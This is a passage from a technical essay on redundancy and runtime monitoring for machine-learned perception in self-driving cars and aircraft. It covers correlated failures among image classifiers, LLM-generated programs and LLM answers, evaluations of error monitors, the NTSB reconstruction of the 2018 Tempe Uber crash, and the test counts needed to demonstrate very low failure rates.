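| Together, penalty of 100 | 0.43 | 93% | 64% |

The moderate penalty helps a system that needs only one correct network, such as a car that brakes when any detector reports a person. It slightly harms a majority vote. Under the strong penalty, the fifth network was right only 39 per cent of the time. It disagreed with the others mostly by being wrong, which lowers the correlation without protecting anyone. If five networks with an accuracy of 91 per cent failed independently, at least three of them would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. (The paper's own table prints 96 per cent, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

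Giving the networks different inputs worked better. In another experiment, five networks each saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and mean φ was only 0.24 without any penalty. Individual networks were right between 70 and 82 per cent of the time, and adding up their probabilities gave the correct digit 89 per cent of the time. A majority vote was right only 82 per cent of the time, no better than the best single network, but would have been right about 90 per cent of the time if their errors had been independent. Penalties for shared mistakes no longer improved the result.

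The digits, letters and small photographs in these experiments are much simpler than a street at night, and Gottschalk and colleagues call their results preliminary. The experiments also used different angles in place of real sensors. A camera and a lidar differ physically, so their failures could overlap less than those of two views of one digit, but they could also overlap more, because nothing in the experiment blocked both views the way a van can block both sensors. The results are good evidence against assuming independence but a poor basis for estimating φ in a real car.

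### Programs written by language models

Language models have made N-version programming easier, since one person can generate a dozen versions of a program in minutes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested whether those versions fail independently. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, much as an N-version project would screen its candidates.

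One study compared pairs of faulty programs that solve the same problem. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, the expected number of shared failures is *F*₁*F*₂/*T*. The score for joint failure is the observed number minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation expected by chance. For example, if two programs each fail three of ten tests, the expected number is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.7. The pair scores about 1.6 with two shared failures and 3 with three.

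The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs, and about 66 per cent of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, the average was 3.39 and 72 per cent of pairs overlapped significantly.

The raw scores exaggerate the difference, because the maximum possible score grows with the number of tests. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests score √(*T* − 1), which is 3 for the ten ordinary tests and about 4.4 for the edge cases, which averaged 20.6 per problem. Dividing a score by this maximum gives φ. If all ten ordinary tests entered the score, the average scores correspond to a φ of about 0.68 for ordinary inputs and 0.77 for edge cases. These figures describe only faulty programs, so they are not directly comparable with the figures for image classifiers, which cover every input.

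Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes, counting a system as correct only if it passed every test for a problem. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The gain from using five programs was 44% of what five independent programs would have given, which implies that independent programs would have reached about 0.95. The percentage was nearly the same for three programs.

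| Five versions | Share of the independent gain if the same | Share if different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Using different models mattered most, and changing the prompt did very little, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. Which models were combined also made a large difference. Programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had a joint-failure score of only 0.80, and five versions from this pair achieved 0.69 of the gain that independent failures would give. But no combination beat the best model alone. Mixing programs from the two strongest models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, gave a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

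Voting can still remove many failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a vote among three programs written by AI agents reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs from 15 problems to find out why they failed. In one problem, a program had to determine whether values in a grid were connected. The 34 faulty solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored how the values were arranged. On a different set of tests, those programs might have failed together more often.

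All these problems had precise specifications and one correct output for each input, and the finished programs are ordinary code that a person can read and correct. The study therefore tests learned models as programmers, rather than components whose functions are themselves learned. Nogueira and colleagues regard such tasks as the best case for independence, because vague requirements would add shared misunderstandings. That seems right for software, but it applies less well to perception, where designers can give each channel a different sensor. Giving channels different inputs reduced correlation most in the image experiments, but every program in this study received the same input.

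### Shared answers and more capable models

When a voter compares three channels, two wrong channels outvote the correct one only if they give the same wrong answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33 per cent. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choice. These figures do not measure how often two models fail on the same question, since two models could share only a few failures and still choose the same wrong option each time.

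Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which had no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22 per cent of the set. Agreement that close suggests some shared origin. A designer who picked those two models because they came from different suppliers would in effect have had one channel.

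Kim and colleagues also found more agreement between models that were more accurate, even after allowing for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two models with 90 per cent accuracy will both be right on 81 per cent of questions by chance, so a simple count of matching answers makes accurate models look alike. Their measure corrects for this:

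κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement measure κ uses the probability each model assigns to every option and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. κ tended to be higher for more accurate models.

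Models' errors may overlap more as they improve even if the models are not becoming alike, because the questions they still get wrong may be those with an especially tempting wrong option, or those where the answer key is mistaken and accurate models agree on the truth. Goel and colleagues checked the effect of difficulty and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which counts against the first possibility but does not exclude the second. They leave the cause open, but found a stronger trend among models trained to follow instructions, and in a preliminary analysis an alternative architecture, Mamba, did not seem to be enough to restore diversity.

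Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in code, where stronger models shared fewer failures with the others. The two results may be compatible. In the code study, weaker models often used an algorithm that was too slow for large inputs, and the strongest models avoided that mistake, so their failures overlapped less with those of the weaker models. Goel and colleagues instead compared models of similar accuracy. Their comparison is more relevant to a designer who wants several of the best models, but it rests on multiple-choice questions and on models that were on a public leaderboard by early 2025.

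The overlap in errors remains large in later work on newer models, though that work does not settle whether the trend continues. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

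The amount of overlap depends on the task. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 for five models on 500 everyday calculation problems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three older models (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini), taking both size and direction into account. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an unforeseeable event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. But human forecasters face the same events, and the paper puts the usual correlation between their errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

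### When every component fails at once

The correlations so far compare two components at a time, which is not enough to predict how three or more will behave. Suppose each of three detectors fails on 20 of 1,000 images, and each pair shares 10 failures, so φ is 0.49 for every pair. If all three pairs share the same 10 images, all three detectors fail together on those images, and a majority vote is wrong on 10. If each pair shares a separate set of 10, the three detectors never all fail together, but a majority vote is wrong on 30.

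If β is the share of questions that all the models in a group get wrong, any method that selects one of their answers can be right on at most 1 − β of questions, whether it votes or picks the most promising model for each question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that for three or more models, the individual failure rates and pairwise correlations do not determine β.

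Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading ones of mid-2026, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise overlaps predicted that all would fail on 2.1 per cent, and a version that fitted every pair separately predicted 2.3 per cent. Chen concludes that a small group of problems defeats all the models for some common reason, which comparisons between pairs cannot reveal. A similar excess appeared when the models wrote code, where all of them failed on 7.9 per cent of the tasks.

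The number of cases is small, and Chen's 95 per cent confidence interval for β runs from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. Mistakes in the answer key could also account for some of the 17 problems. The direction of the error still matters for safety, because a designer who calculates how often a large group fails together from the measured overlap between pairs may underestimate it by a factor of two or more.

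The form of the question also affects how often models all fail together. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without offering a choice of answers, all the models failed on the same 12.7 per cent of them. In a multiple-choice test, a few of 67 models will usually pick the right option by luck, which hides the questions that none of them can answer. A pedestrian detector gets no list of options either, so multiple-choice results probably understate the risk that all channels fail together on an open-ended task.

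### What reduces the correlation

The easiest measures do the least to make components fail independently. New starting weights hardly changed φ for image classifiers, and new prompts hardly changed the overlap between programs. Changing only the architecture also had little effect in the image experiments, although language models that share an architecture agree more on wrong answers. These measures change how a component arrives at its function, but not the examples it learned from.

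Choosing a model from another supplier makes failures only slightly more independent. On a mixture of general questions, Chen measured an average φ of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families, compared with 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. Large language models learn from much of the same public text, which may explain the small difference, but neither Chen nor Kim and colleagues isolate that cause. Training image classifiers on separate data did reduce φ, but it also lowered accuracy enough to cancel the benefit.

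Giving channels different inputs has worked best among the measures tested on perception, and Littlewood and Miller's model explains how such channels could fail together even less often than independent ones would. Channels can still fail together when something blocks the view of several sensors, or when developers share an incomplete idea of a pedestrian and it shapes the labels used to train every channel. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes a similar point about software, that combining different models can help against faults in implementing a specification but not against a fault in the specification itself.

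Designers can also train many candidates and choose the combination whose failures overlap least. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that picking the most accurate models would be best if their errors were independent, but that with real models, a less accurate and more varied group can do better. Designers need to select by the rate of joint failure or the failure rate of the actual vote, because a low correlation between failures (φ) may only mean that one member is poor. They also need to check the chosen group on fresh data, since the combination with the least overlap among hundreds of candidates will have ranked first partly by luck.

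Two detectors can have a low average φ and still often fail together for particular groups, such as wheelchair users at dusk. Developers would have to measure joint failures separately for such groups, which requires many labelled examples of people who seldom appear in the data. They would also have to repeat the measurement whenever they retrain either detector, because an update that corrects one detector's mistakes can leave it with the other's weaknesses.

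## Whether a guard can recognise the failures that matter

Since separately trained components often fail together, a system also needs a way to recognise an error that all its channels share. A conventional guard can do this where its own instruments measure the hazard, as with the drone inside its fence. They may not be enough for a pedestrian, because radar can detect an object without establishing whether it is a person or a road sign. A learned guard can make that distinction, but it may have been trained on the same kind of data as the component it watches, and so miss the same people. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards for self-driving cars can hardly avoid learned perception. How much such a guard contributes depends on which errors it detects, which researchers have begun to measure.

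### The signals available to a monitor

While the car is driving, nobody supplies the correct answer for each image, so a monitor has to use some other signal to detect outputs that are probably wrong.

| Kind of monitor | Signal | Example of an alarm | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical plausibility | The output breaks a rule about size, position or speed | A box around a person four metres tall | A missing box |
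| Unusual input | The input is unlike the training data | An image far darker than any in training | A mistake in an ordinary-looking street |
| Uncertainty | The component's confidence is low, or its answer varies when parts of it are switched off at random | A person reported with a score of 0.52 | A confident mistake |
| Disagreement | Two models or sensors give different results | The lidar channel reports a person and the camera channel does not | A mistake that both make |
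| Consistency over time | Successive outputs do not fit together | A person vanishes from one image to the next | A person the detector never finds |

A detector that misses the man in the wheelchair in every image could get past all five guards. An empty road is physically possible, and the street looks like many in the training data. If the detector draws no box around him, there may be no score to check. A second detector with the same gap in its data agrees with the first, and a check for objects that vanish between images isn't triggered because he was never detected.

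A guard could also monitor the network's internal state. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that guidance from the aviation regulator EASA names three things to monitor: the input, the output and the network's internal representation of the situation. Methods exist for the first two. For the third, the paper proposes discarding an answer if the internal features the network normally relies on are absent. This could expose a confident answer based on the wrong evidence, such as snow. However, engineers need to know which features matter, and the network can still give a wrong answer when the right features are active.

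### Missed errors and false alarms

A missed error is a wrong output that raises no alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm about a correct output. Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold set by the designer. Lowering the threshold reduces missed errors but adds false alarms.

A monitor can do well on both counts and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector is wrong on one image in 1,000. Its monitor catches 95 per cent of the wrong outputs and raises an alarm on only 2 per cent of the correct ones. In 100,000 images there are 100 errors, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises an alarm on 2 per cent of the other 99,900 images, which is 1,998 false alarms. Of 2,093 alarms, about 95 per cent are false. In general,

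share of alarms that are correct = *se* / [*se* + *f*(1 − *e*)]

where *e* is the component's error rate, *s* the share of errors that the monitor catches and *f* the share of correct outputs on which it raises an alarm.

For half the alarms to be correct in this example, *f* would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Improving the detector reduces the share of alarms that are correct. If the detector is wrong on one image in 10,000 and the monitor stays the same, only about one alarm in 200 is correct.

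At ten images a second, a 2 per cent false-alarm rate means a false alarm every five seconds on average, so the car cannot brake at every alarm. The designer could require five alarms in a row before braking, but successive images are not independent, as with the "No Entry" sign, so false alarms will often come in runs. The rule also delays braking by about half a second, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres.

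### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Much research on monitors has concentrated on detecting inputs unlike the training data, known as out-of-distribution detection. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, gives a practical reason: correct answers are often unavailable once a system is in use, so engineers use changes in the data as a proxy for lost accuracy.

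Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that detecting out-of-distribution inputs is the wrong target for a guard. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right, and point out that this set differs from the training distribution, because a network can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one.

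One of their networks correctly classified 93.7 per cent of a standard set of small photographs. It still classified 80.4 per cent correctly when they doubled the brightness, and 37.9 per cent when they quadrupled it. There is no obvious point at which the images become unusual. A monitor that rejected every photograph at double brightness would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught. It would also accept all the originals, including the 6.3 per cent that the network got wrong.

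Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs, using their knowledge of which images came from the ordinary test set. They tested it in 54 scenarios, pairing each of 27 sets of unusual images with each of two networks. The detector should have done best on images of things outside the network's categories, since the network cannot be right about those. In most of those scenarios, it still missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors. It did worse on altered images and on images that an attacker had manipulated.

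The share of missed errors also depends on how common unusual images are. Suppose one image in 100 shows something outside the network's categories, and the network gets 6.3 per cent of the other 99 wrong. That makes about 7.2 errors per 100 images. The perfect detector catches one of them and misses the other 6.2, or 86 per cent. A car that mostly drives on familiar streets is closer to this case than to a test set with many unusual images.

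Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of the networks' errors but had no such lead in detecting unusual inputs. A designer who chose a monitor by how well it detects unusual inputs could therefore reject the one that catches the most errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same criterion as Guérin and colleagues, under which a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, however unusual the input.

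The change of criterion also affects how engineers build a monitor. They usually fit it to the network's training images as examples of what is safe, but the network may misclassify some of those images. One network got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. Leaving out misclassified images when fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised the average share of errors it caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no loss of precision.

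### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested several kinds of monitor together on one task. Their network finds the runway in camera images during an aircraft's approach. They sort monitors by the threat each addresses:

- An operating-conditions monitor detects departures from the operational design domain. It mostly applies written rules to data from other sensors, so engineers can verify it.
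- An unusual-input monitor detects images that lie within the permitted conditions but are unlike the training data. It examines only the input.
- A model-error monitor looks for signs of failure in the network's internal values or outputs.

Many published detectors of unusual inputs belong in the third group because they use values that the network computes. When one raises an alarm, engineers cannot tell whether the image was unusual or the network misread a normal one.

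Dario and colleagues' first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude lay within set ranges, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and a roll of at most 10 degrees. It could not check the weather because the dataset did not record it. The second monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are), and rejected the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training set. The third rejected a result if values in the network's last layer fell outside the ranges recorded during correct detections.

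The training data show how hard it is to keep to an operational design domain. Only about 64 per cent of the 12,212 synthetic images in an existing dataset for this task met the domain's conditions. Dario and colleagues trained a small detector on 6,410 of these, showing 22 runways, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. It was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images, counting any runway that it missed, placed too inaccurately or reported where there was none. The percentages below are calculated from their published rates.

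| Monitors in use | Images rejected | Errors caught | Alarms that were false | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 23% | 78% | 19.6% |
| Unusual input | 19.1% | 20% | 79% | 19.9% |
| Model error | 10.6% | 20% | 62% | 18.1% |
| Operating conditions and model error | 27.7% | 37% | 73% | 17.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 76% | 17.7% |

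Together the monitors caught nearly half the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds complement each other. But a monitor that rejected 40.8 per cent of the images at random would, on average, catch the same percentage of the errors. By that standard, the first two monitors did hardly better than chance on this test set, and the model-error monitor did about twice as well as chance. The unusual-input monitor, when added to the other two, caught more errors only by rejecting more images, and the error rate on the remaining images did not fall.

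This comparison is somewhat unfair to the operating-conditions monitor. If nobody has approved the network for a steep roll, the monitor is right to reject the image even when the network finds the runway. The error count is also strict, because it includes boxes that are only slightly out of place, which can't be detected from an image's brightness. Still, Dario and colleagues judge that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems. With a better detector, the share of false alarms would probably be even higher, for the reason in the worked example.

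They then corrupted the test images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. The unusual-input monitor now caught most errors, often by rejecting almost every image. At the lowest level of noise, the detector was wrong on 31.9 per cent of images, and the monitor rejected 99.8 per cent. In the heaviest fog, the monitor rejected about 95 per cent of images, although the detector was right on 71 per cent. Rejecting so many images may be acceptable if such conditions are rare and the aircraft can land without the camera. Under medium "frosted" blur, however, the detector's error rate rose to 38.6 per cent, but the blur hardly affected the four image properties, and the monitor caught only 16 per cent of the errors.

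The model-error monitor depends on the network's own calculations, and it failed when they did. Under the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images, and the monitor caught about 6 per cent of those errors. This is direct evidence that a monitor can share the weakness of the component it monitors. A crude check on the input detected the noise easily, which supports running that check first.

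### Comparing two channels on a model car

A monitor can compare two channels instead of depending on one network's internal values. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built such a monitor for a one-eighth-scale model car. One detector uses a stereo camera and the other a lidar camera. The monitor calculates a zone around the car from its speed and steering angle, discards objects outside the zone, and compares the type, size and distance of the rest. It reports an inconsistency if an object from one detector has no match from the other within set tolerances.

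The monitor was tested in three scenes with a stationary car. A wooden figure that only the lidar channel detected raised no alarm when it stood outside the zone, but the same figure raised one inside the zone. A traffic light that both channels detected raised no alarm. The monitor worked as intended in these scenes, but three static scenes are not enough to estimate an error rate.

In a fourth case, where both channels miss a figure inside the zone, the monitor's algorithm would return "consistent", because it treats two empty lists as agreement. How often this happens depends on how different the channels are. Both used the same type of detector, and the distance calculation relied on lidar data, so the channels were less independent than their separate sensors suggest. Aslam and colleagues left the car's response to an alarm for later work.

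### Learned models that predict risk

Other monitors estimate whether the situation is becoming dangerous. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft approaching a runway that ground vehicles cross. The monitor receives uncertain reports of the vehicles' positions. It represents the scene with a hidden Markov model, which is a set of possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. The model is called hidden because the monitor cannot observe the true state directly. The monitor uses it to calculate the chance of a collision within a given number of steps.

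The monitor learns the probabilities from simulated runs, and some states occur too seldom for a good estimate. It therefore keeps a range for each probability. Suppose the current range runs from *L* to *U*, with a weight of *n* earlier observations. If new data contain *N* visits to a state, and *k* of them lead to a particular next state, the new range is

(*nL* + *k*) / (*n* + *N*) to (*nU* + *k*) / (*n* + *N*)

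as long as the new data fit the old range. Otherwise the method gives the old range less weight.

The range for the probability that a waiting vehicle enters the runway might start at 1 to 99 per cent, with *n* = 10. If the vehicle enters on 5 of 100 occasions, the range narrows to between 4.6 and 13.5 per cent. If another kind of situation has occurred only four times, and the vehicle entered once, the range is 7.9 to 77.9 per cent. The monitor then calculates the risk using the most pessimistic probabilities in these ranges, so its estimates are most cautious where it has the least data.

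Skurka and colleagues compared their monitor with an ideal one that uses the true probabilities. Their monitor overestimates risk, so in most tests it missed fewer dangerous cases than the ideal one, and its false-alarm rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's. Two monitors that learned directly from observations, without a model of the system, were much less accurate. In one test, a model with single estimates instead of ranges underestimated the risk in almost half the cases, while the model with ranges almost never did.

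These results come from simulations in which the designers supplied the states and the possible moves between them. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some of that information in a test based on snakes and ladders, the monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. On the larger airport problems, none of the learned monitors came close to the ideal. The method is cautious about states that have rarely occurred, but it does not protect against a hazard that its designers left out of the model, or against a perception system that misses vehicles more often in use than in the simulation.

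### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did. The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, and it reported no sensor failure during the trip.

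| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
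| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from the type it had assigned to the object and the object's earlier positions. Whenever it changed the type, it discarded the earlier positions. It assumed that an unknown object was stationary and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but the software never tracked her as one type for long enough to predict her path.

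The car had enough time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before the collision, it was about 74 metres from the point of impact, travelling at 20 metres per second. At the software's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 29 metres to stop.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was concerned about false alarms, so it had also designed the software to suppress braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software did not alert the operator when this second began. By the time it ended, a collision was unavoidable, and the design did not allow maximum braking just to reduce the severity of an impact. The software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. If the software had braked up to its limit as soon as it recognised the emergency, and the brakes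 had acted at once, the car would have hit her at less than 20 miles per hour.

The crash shows that redundant sensors are not enough if the step that combines and interprets their data is faulty. Radar and lidar had both detected an object more than five seconds before impact. The software's classification of the object changed, but always indicated something solid near the car's path, and the software discarded the movement history that would have made the danger clear. A separate monitor could have treated the changing classifications as a warning, since such monitors look for inconsistency over time. A guard that tracked obstacles without classifying them, like the middle layer that Bloomfield and Rushby propose, would have kept the woman's earlier positions.

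However, one crash cannot show how often either guard would raise an alarm for an object that never enters the lane. It also cannot show whether separately trained detectors share mistakes, because the fault lay in a rule that people had written. The investigators gave a different probable cause, the operator's failure to monitor the road while she looked at her phone, and said that Uber's weak safety culture contributed. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the investigators that the new version would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. That is the company's own estimate for a crash it had already studied, and it does not cover false alarms.

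### Emergency braking as an independent guard

The car in Tempe already had a second guard, Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which were designed to respond to pedestrians and cyclists as well as cars. Uber's system disabled both whenever its own software was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of redundancy without fully replacing its capabilities, and that Uber reduced the risk by making Volvo's systems available again after the crash.

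This finding supports an independent guard in principle, but it does not measure how many pedestrians the guard would save. The junction tests that Bloomfield and Rushby cite showed that even a system that works as designed leaves some common hazards uncovered. Evidence on false alarms is weaker. Uber's decision to suppress braking shows that its engineers took false alarms seriously, but it does not provide a measured rate, and it concerned Uber's own software rather than Volvo's system.

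Both rates are difficult to measure on the road. An alert driver usually brakes before the emergency system has to, which hides many of the cases that the system would have missed. Needless braking is easier to observe, but someone must check each time whether there was a hazard. False alarms will probably outnumber justified alarms even in a good system. If a car needs emergency braking once in 10,000 hours and brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours, ten of every eleven emergency stops are needless. Whether this is acceptable depends on how often a needless stop causes a rear-end collision.

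A braking system's good record with human drivers would also be only partial evidence that it would work well in a self-driving car. With human drivers, it deals mainly with hazards that people overlook, such as a car that stops while they are looking at a phone. In a self-driving car, it would have to deal with the hazards that the learned driver misses. If those are mostly people who are hard to detect in the dark, the system could perform much worse than its record suggests, especially if it also uses a camera and a learned detector. Engineers would therefore have to test it in situations where the learned driver fails.

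## Whether the reliability of the whole can be shown

A system may be very reliable even if nobody can demonstrate it. Fränzle and Hein, in *Safer Than Perception*, treat reaching an extremely low error rate and giving evidence for it as separate problems, both very hard. Redundancy can help a system reach such a rate. Some engineers hope it will also make the rate easier to demonstrate, because they could test each channel to a modest standard and calculate the reliability of the whole system from the results.

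### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose testers run a component on *n* independent inputs, drawn from the same mixture as in real use, and it never fails. If its probability of failure on demand is *p*, this happens with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the component is no worse than *p*, the testers need enough inputs that a component at the limit would pass them all at most 5 per cent of the time:

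(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*

Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and supporting a claim of one in 100 million takes about 300 million. If the component fails once during testing, the number of tests needed rises from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, where *p* is the claimed probability of failure per demand. The component also has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing the failure-free test. A component that fails at exactly the claimed rate has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and one that fails at a tenth of that rate has about a 74 per cent chance.

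The same arithmetic applies to failures per hour. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed the same figure for self-driving cars in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, though the acceptable rate is still under debate. They put the rate for human drivers at one fatal accident per million hours and assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. German figures in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* suggest a lower human rate, about one death per 250 million kilometres, or one per 2.5 to 5 million hours at ordinary speeds.

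| Target | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One in a million hours (human drivers, by Mobileye's estimate) | 3 million |
| One in 2.5 to 5 million hours (human drivers in Germany) | 7.5 to 15 million |
| One in a billion hours (aircraft, and Mobileye's proposal for cars) | 3 billion |

A thousand cars driving day and night would need about 340 years to cover three billion hours.

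Perception tests also need people to label the images. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* estimates the cost of labelling under favourable assumptions: one image for every ten metres driven, a car ten times safer than a human driver, and half of the permitted risk reserved for perception. The test would still need 1.5 trillion images, and labelling them would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

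Aircraft makers do not run such tests either. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that for targets this strict, engineers must combine testing with a near-complete understanding of how the system works and how its design removes each hazard. Engineers have that understanding of a conventional flight computer but not of a trained network, so they have to rely more on testing for learned components.

### Testing the channels separately

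Redundancy seems to reduce the testing needed to show that the whole is reliable. If a camera channel and a lidar channel each fail at most once in 10,000 demands, and they fail independently, both fail together at most once in 100 million. Testers would need 30,000 tests for each channel instead of 300 million for the pair. But 95 per cent confidence in each claim gives only 90 per cent confidence in both. Raising that to 95 per cent would take about 37,000 tests per channel, which is still 4,000 times fewer in total than testing the pair. In the German estimate, two independent channels would reduce the 1.5 trillion images to 52 million, and three would reduce them to 1.5 million.

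Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed this argument for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Their car has three perception subsystems, each built separately on a different technology, and a situation counts as dangerous if at least two of them report danger. A subsystem can miss a real danger or report a "ghost", a danger that does not exist. The argument does not require complete independence. It assumes that for any two subsystems,

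P(both fail) ≤ *c* × P(one fails) × P(the other fails)

where *c* is a constant that limits how much more often they fail together than independent subsystems would. If each subsystem has a probability of at most *p* for each kind of mistake, three pairs and two kinds of mistake give

P(the system makes a dangerous mistake) ≤ 6*cp*²

With *c* = 1 and *p* = 0.00001, the result is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target of one in a billion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough, instead of a billion. The 3/*p* rule requires about 300,000 hours, which is still far less than a billion.

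The paper supports the assumption with the physics of the sensors. Radar works in bad weather but can misread metal objects, which rarely cause camera errors. Fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects, while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there, because particles in the air reflect its light. These differences are good reasons to expect less overlap in failures than between two cameras. However, the paper reports no measurements of *c*, and these reasons do not cover blocked views or gaps common to all the training data.

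Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), at the Technical University of Munich and Audi, reached similar figures in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*. They calculated that a direct test for a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take about two billion hours. With three independent sensors and a two-out-of-three vote, each sensor would need testing for only about 1,000 hours.

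### What a small correlation costs

The saving disappears quickly when failures overlap. Take φ = 0.6, roughly the correlation between the errors of small image classifiers, purely as an illustration, since nobody has measured φ for channels that fail once in 10,000 demands. The formula for joint failure gives

0.0001² + 0.6 × 0.0001 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.00006

The two channels fail together about six times in 100,000 demands, roughly 6,000 times more often than they would if their failures were independent. Adding the second channel therefore lowers the failure rate by less than half.

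Mobileye's constant *c* does not solve this problem, because for a given correlation it grows as the subsystems improve:

*c* = 1 + φ(1 − *p*)/*p*

At *p* = 0.00001, even a correlation of 0.01 makes *c* about 1,000. The bound then rises to 6 × 10⁻⁷, 600 times the target. An engineer who considers a *c* of 5 or 10 generous is therefore assuming a correlation below 0.0001.

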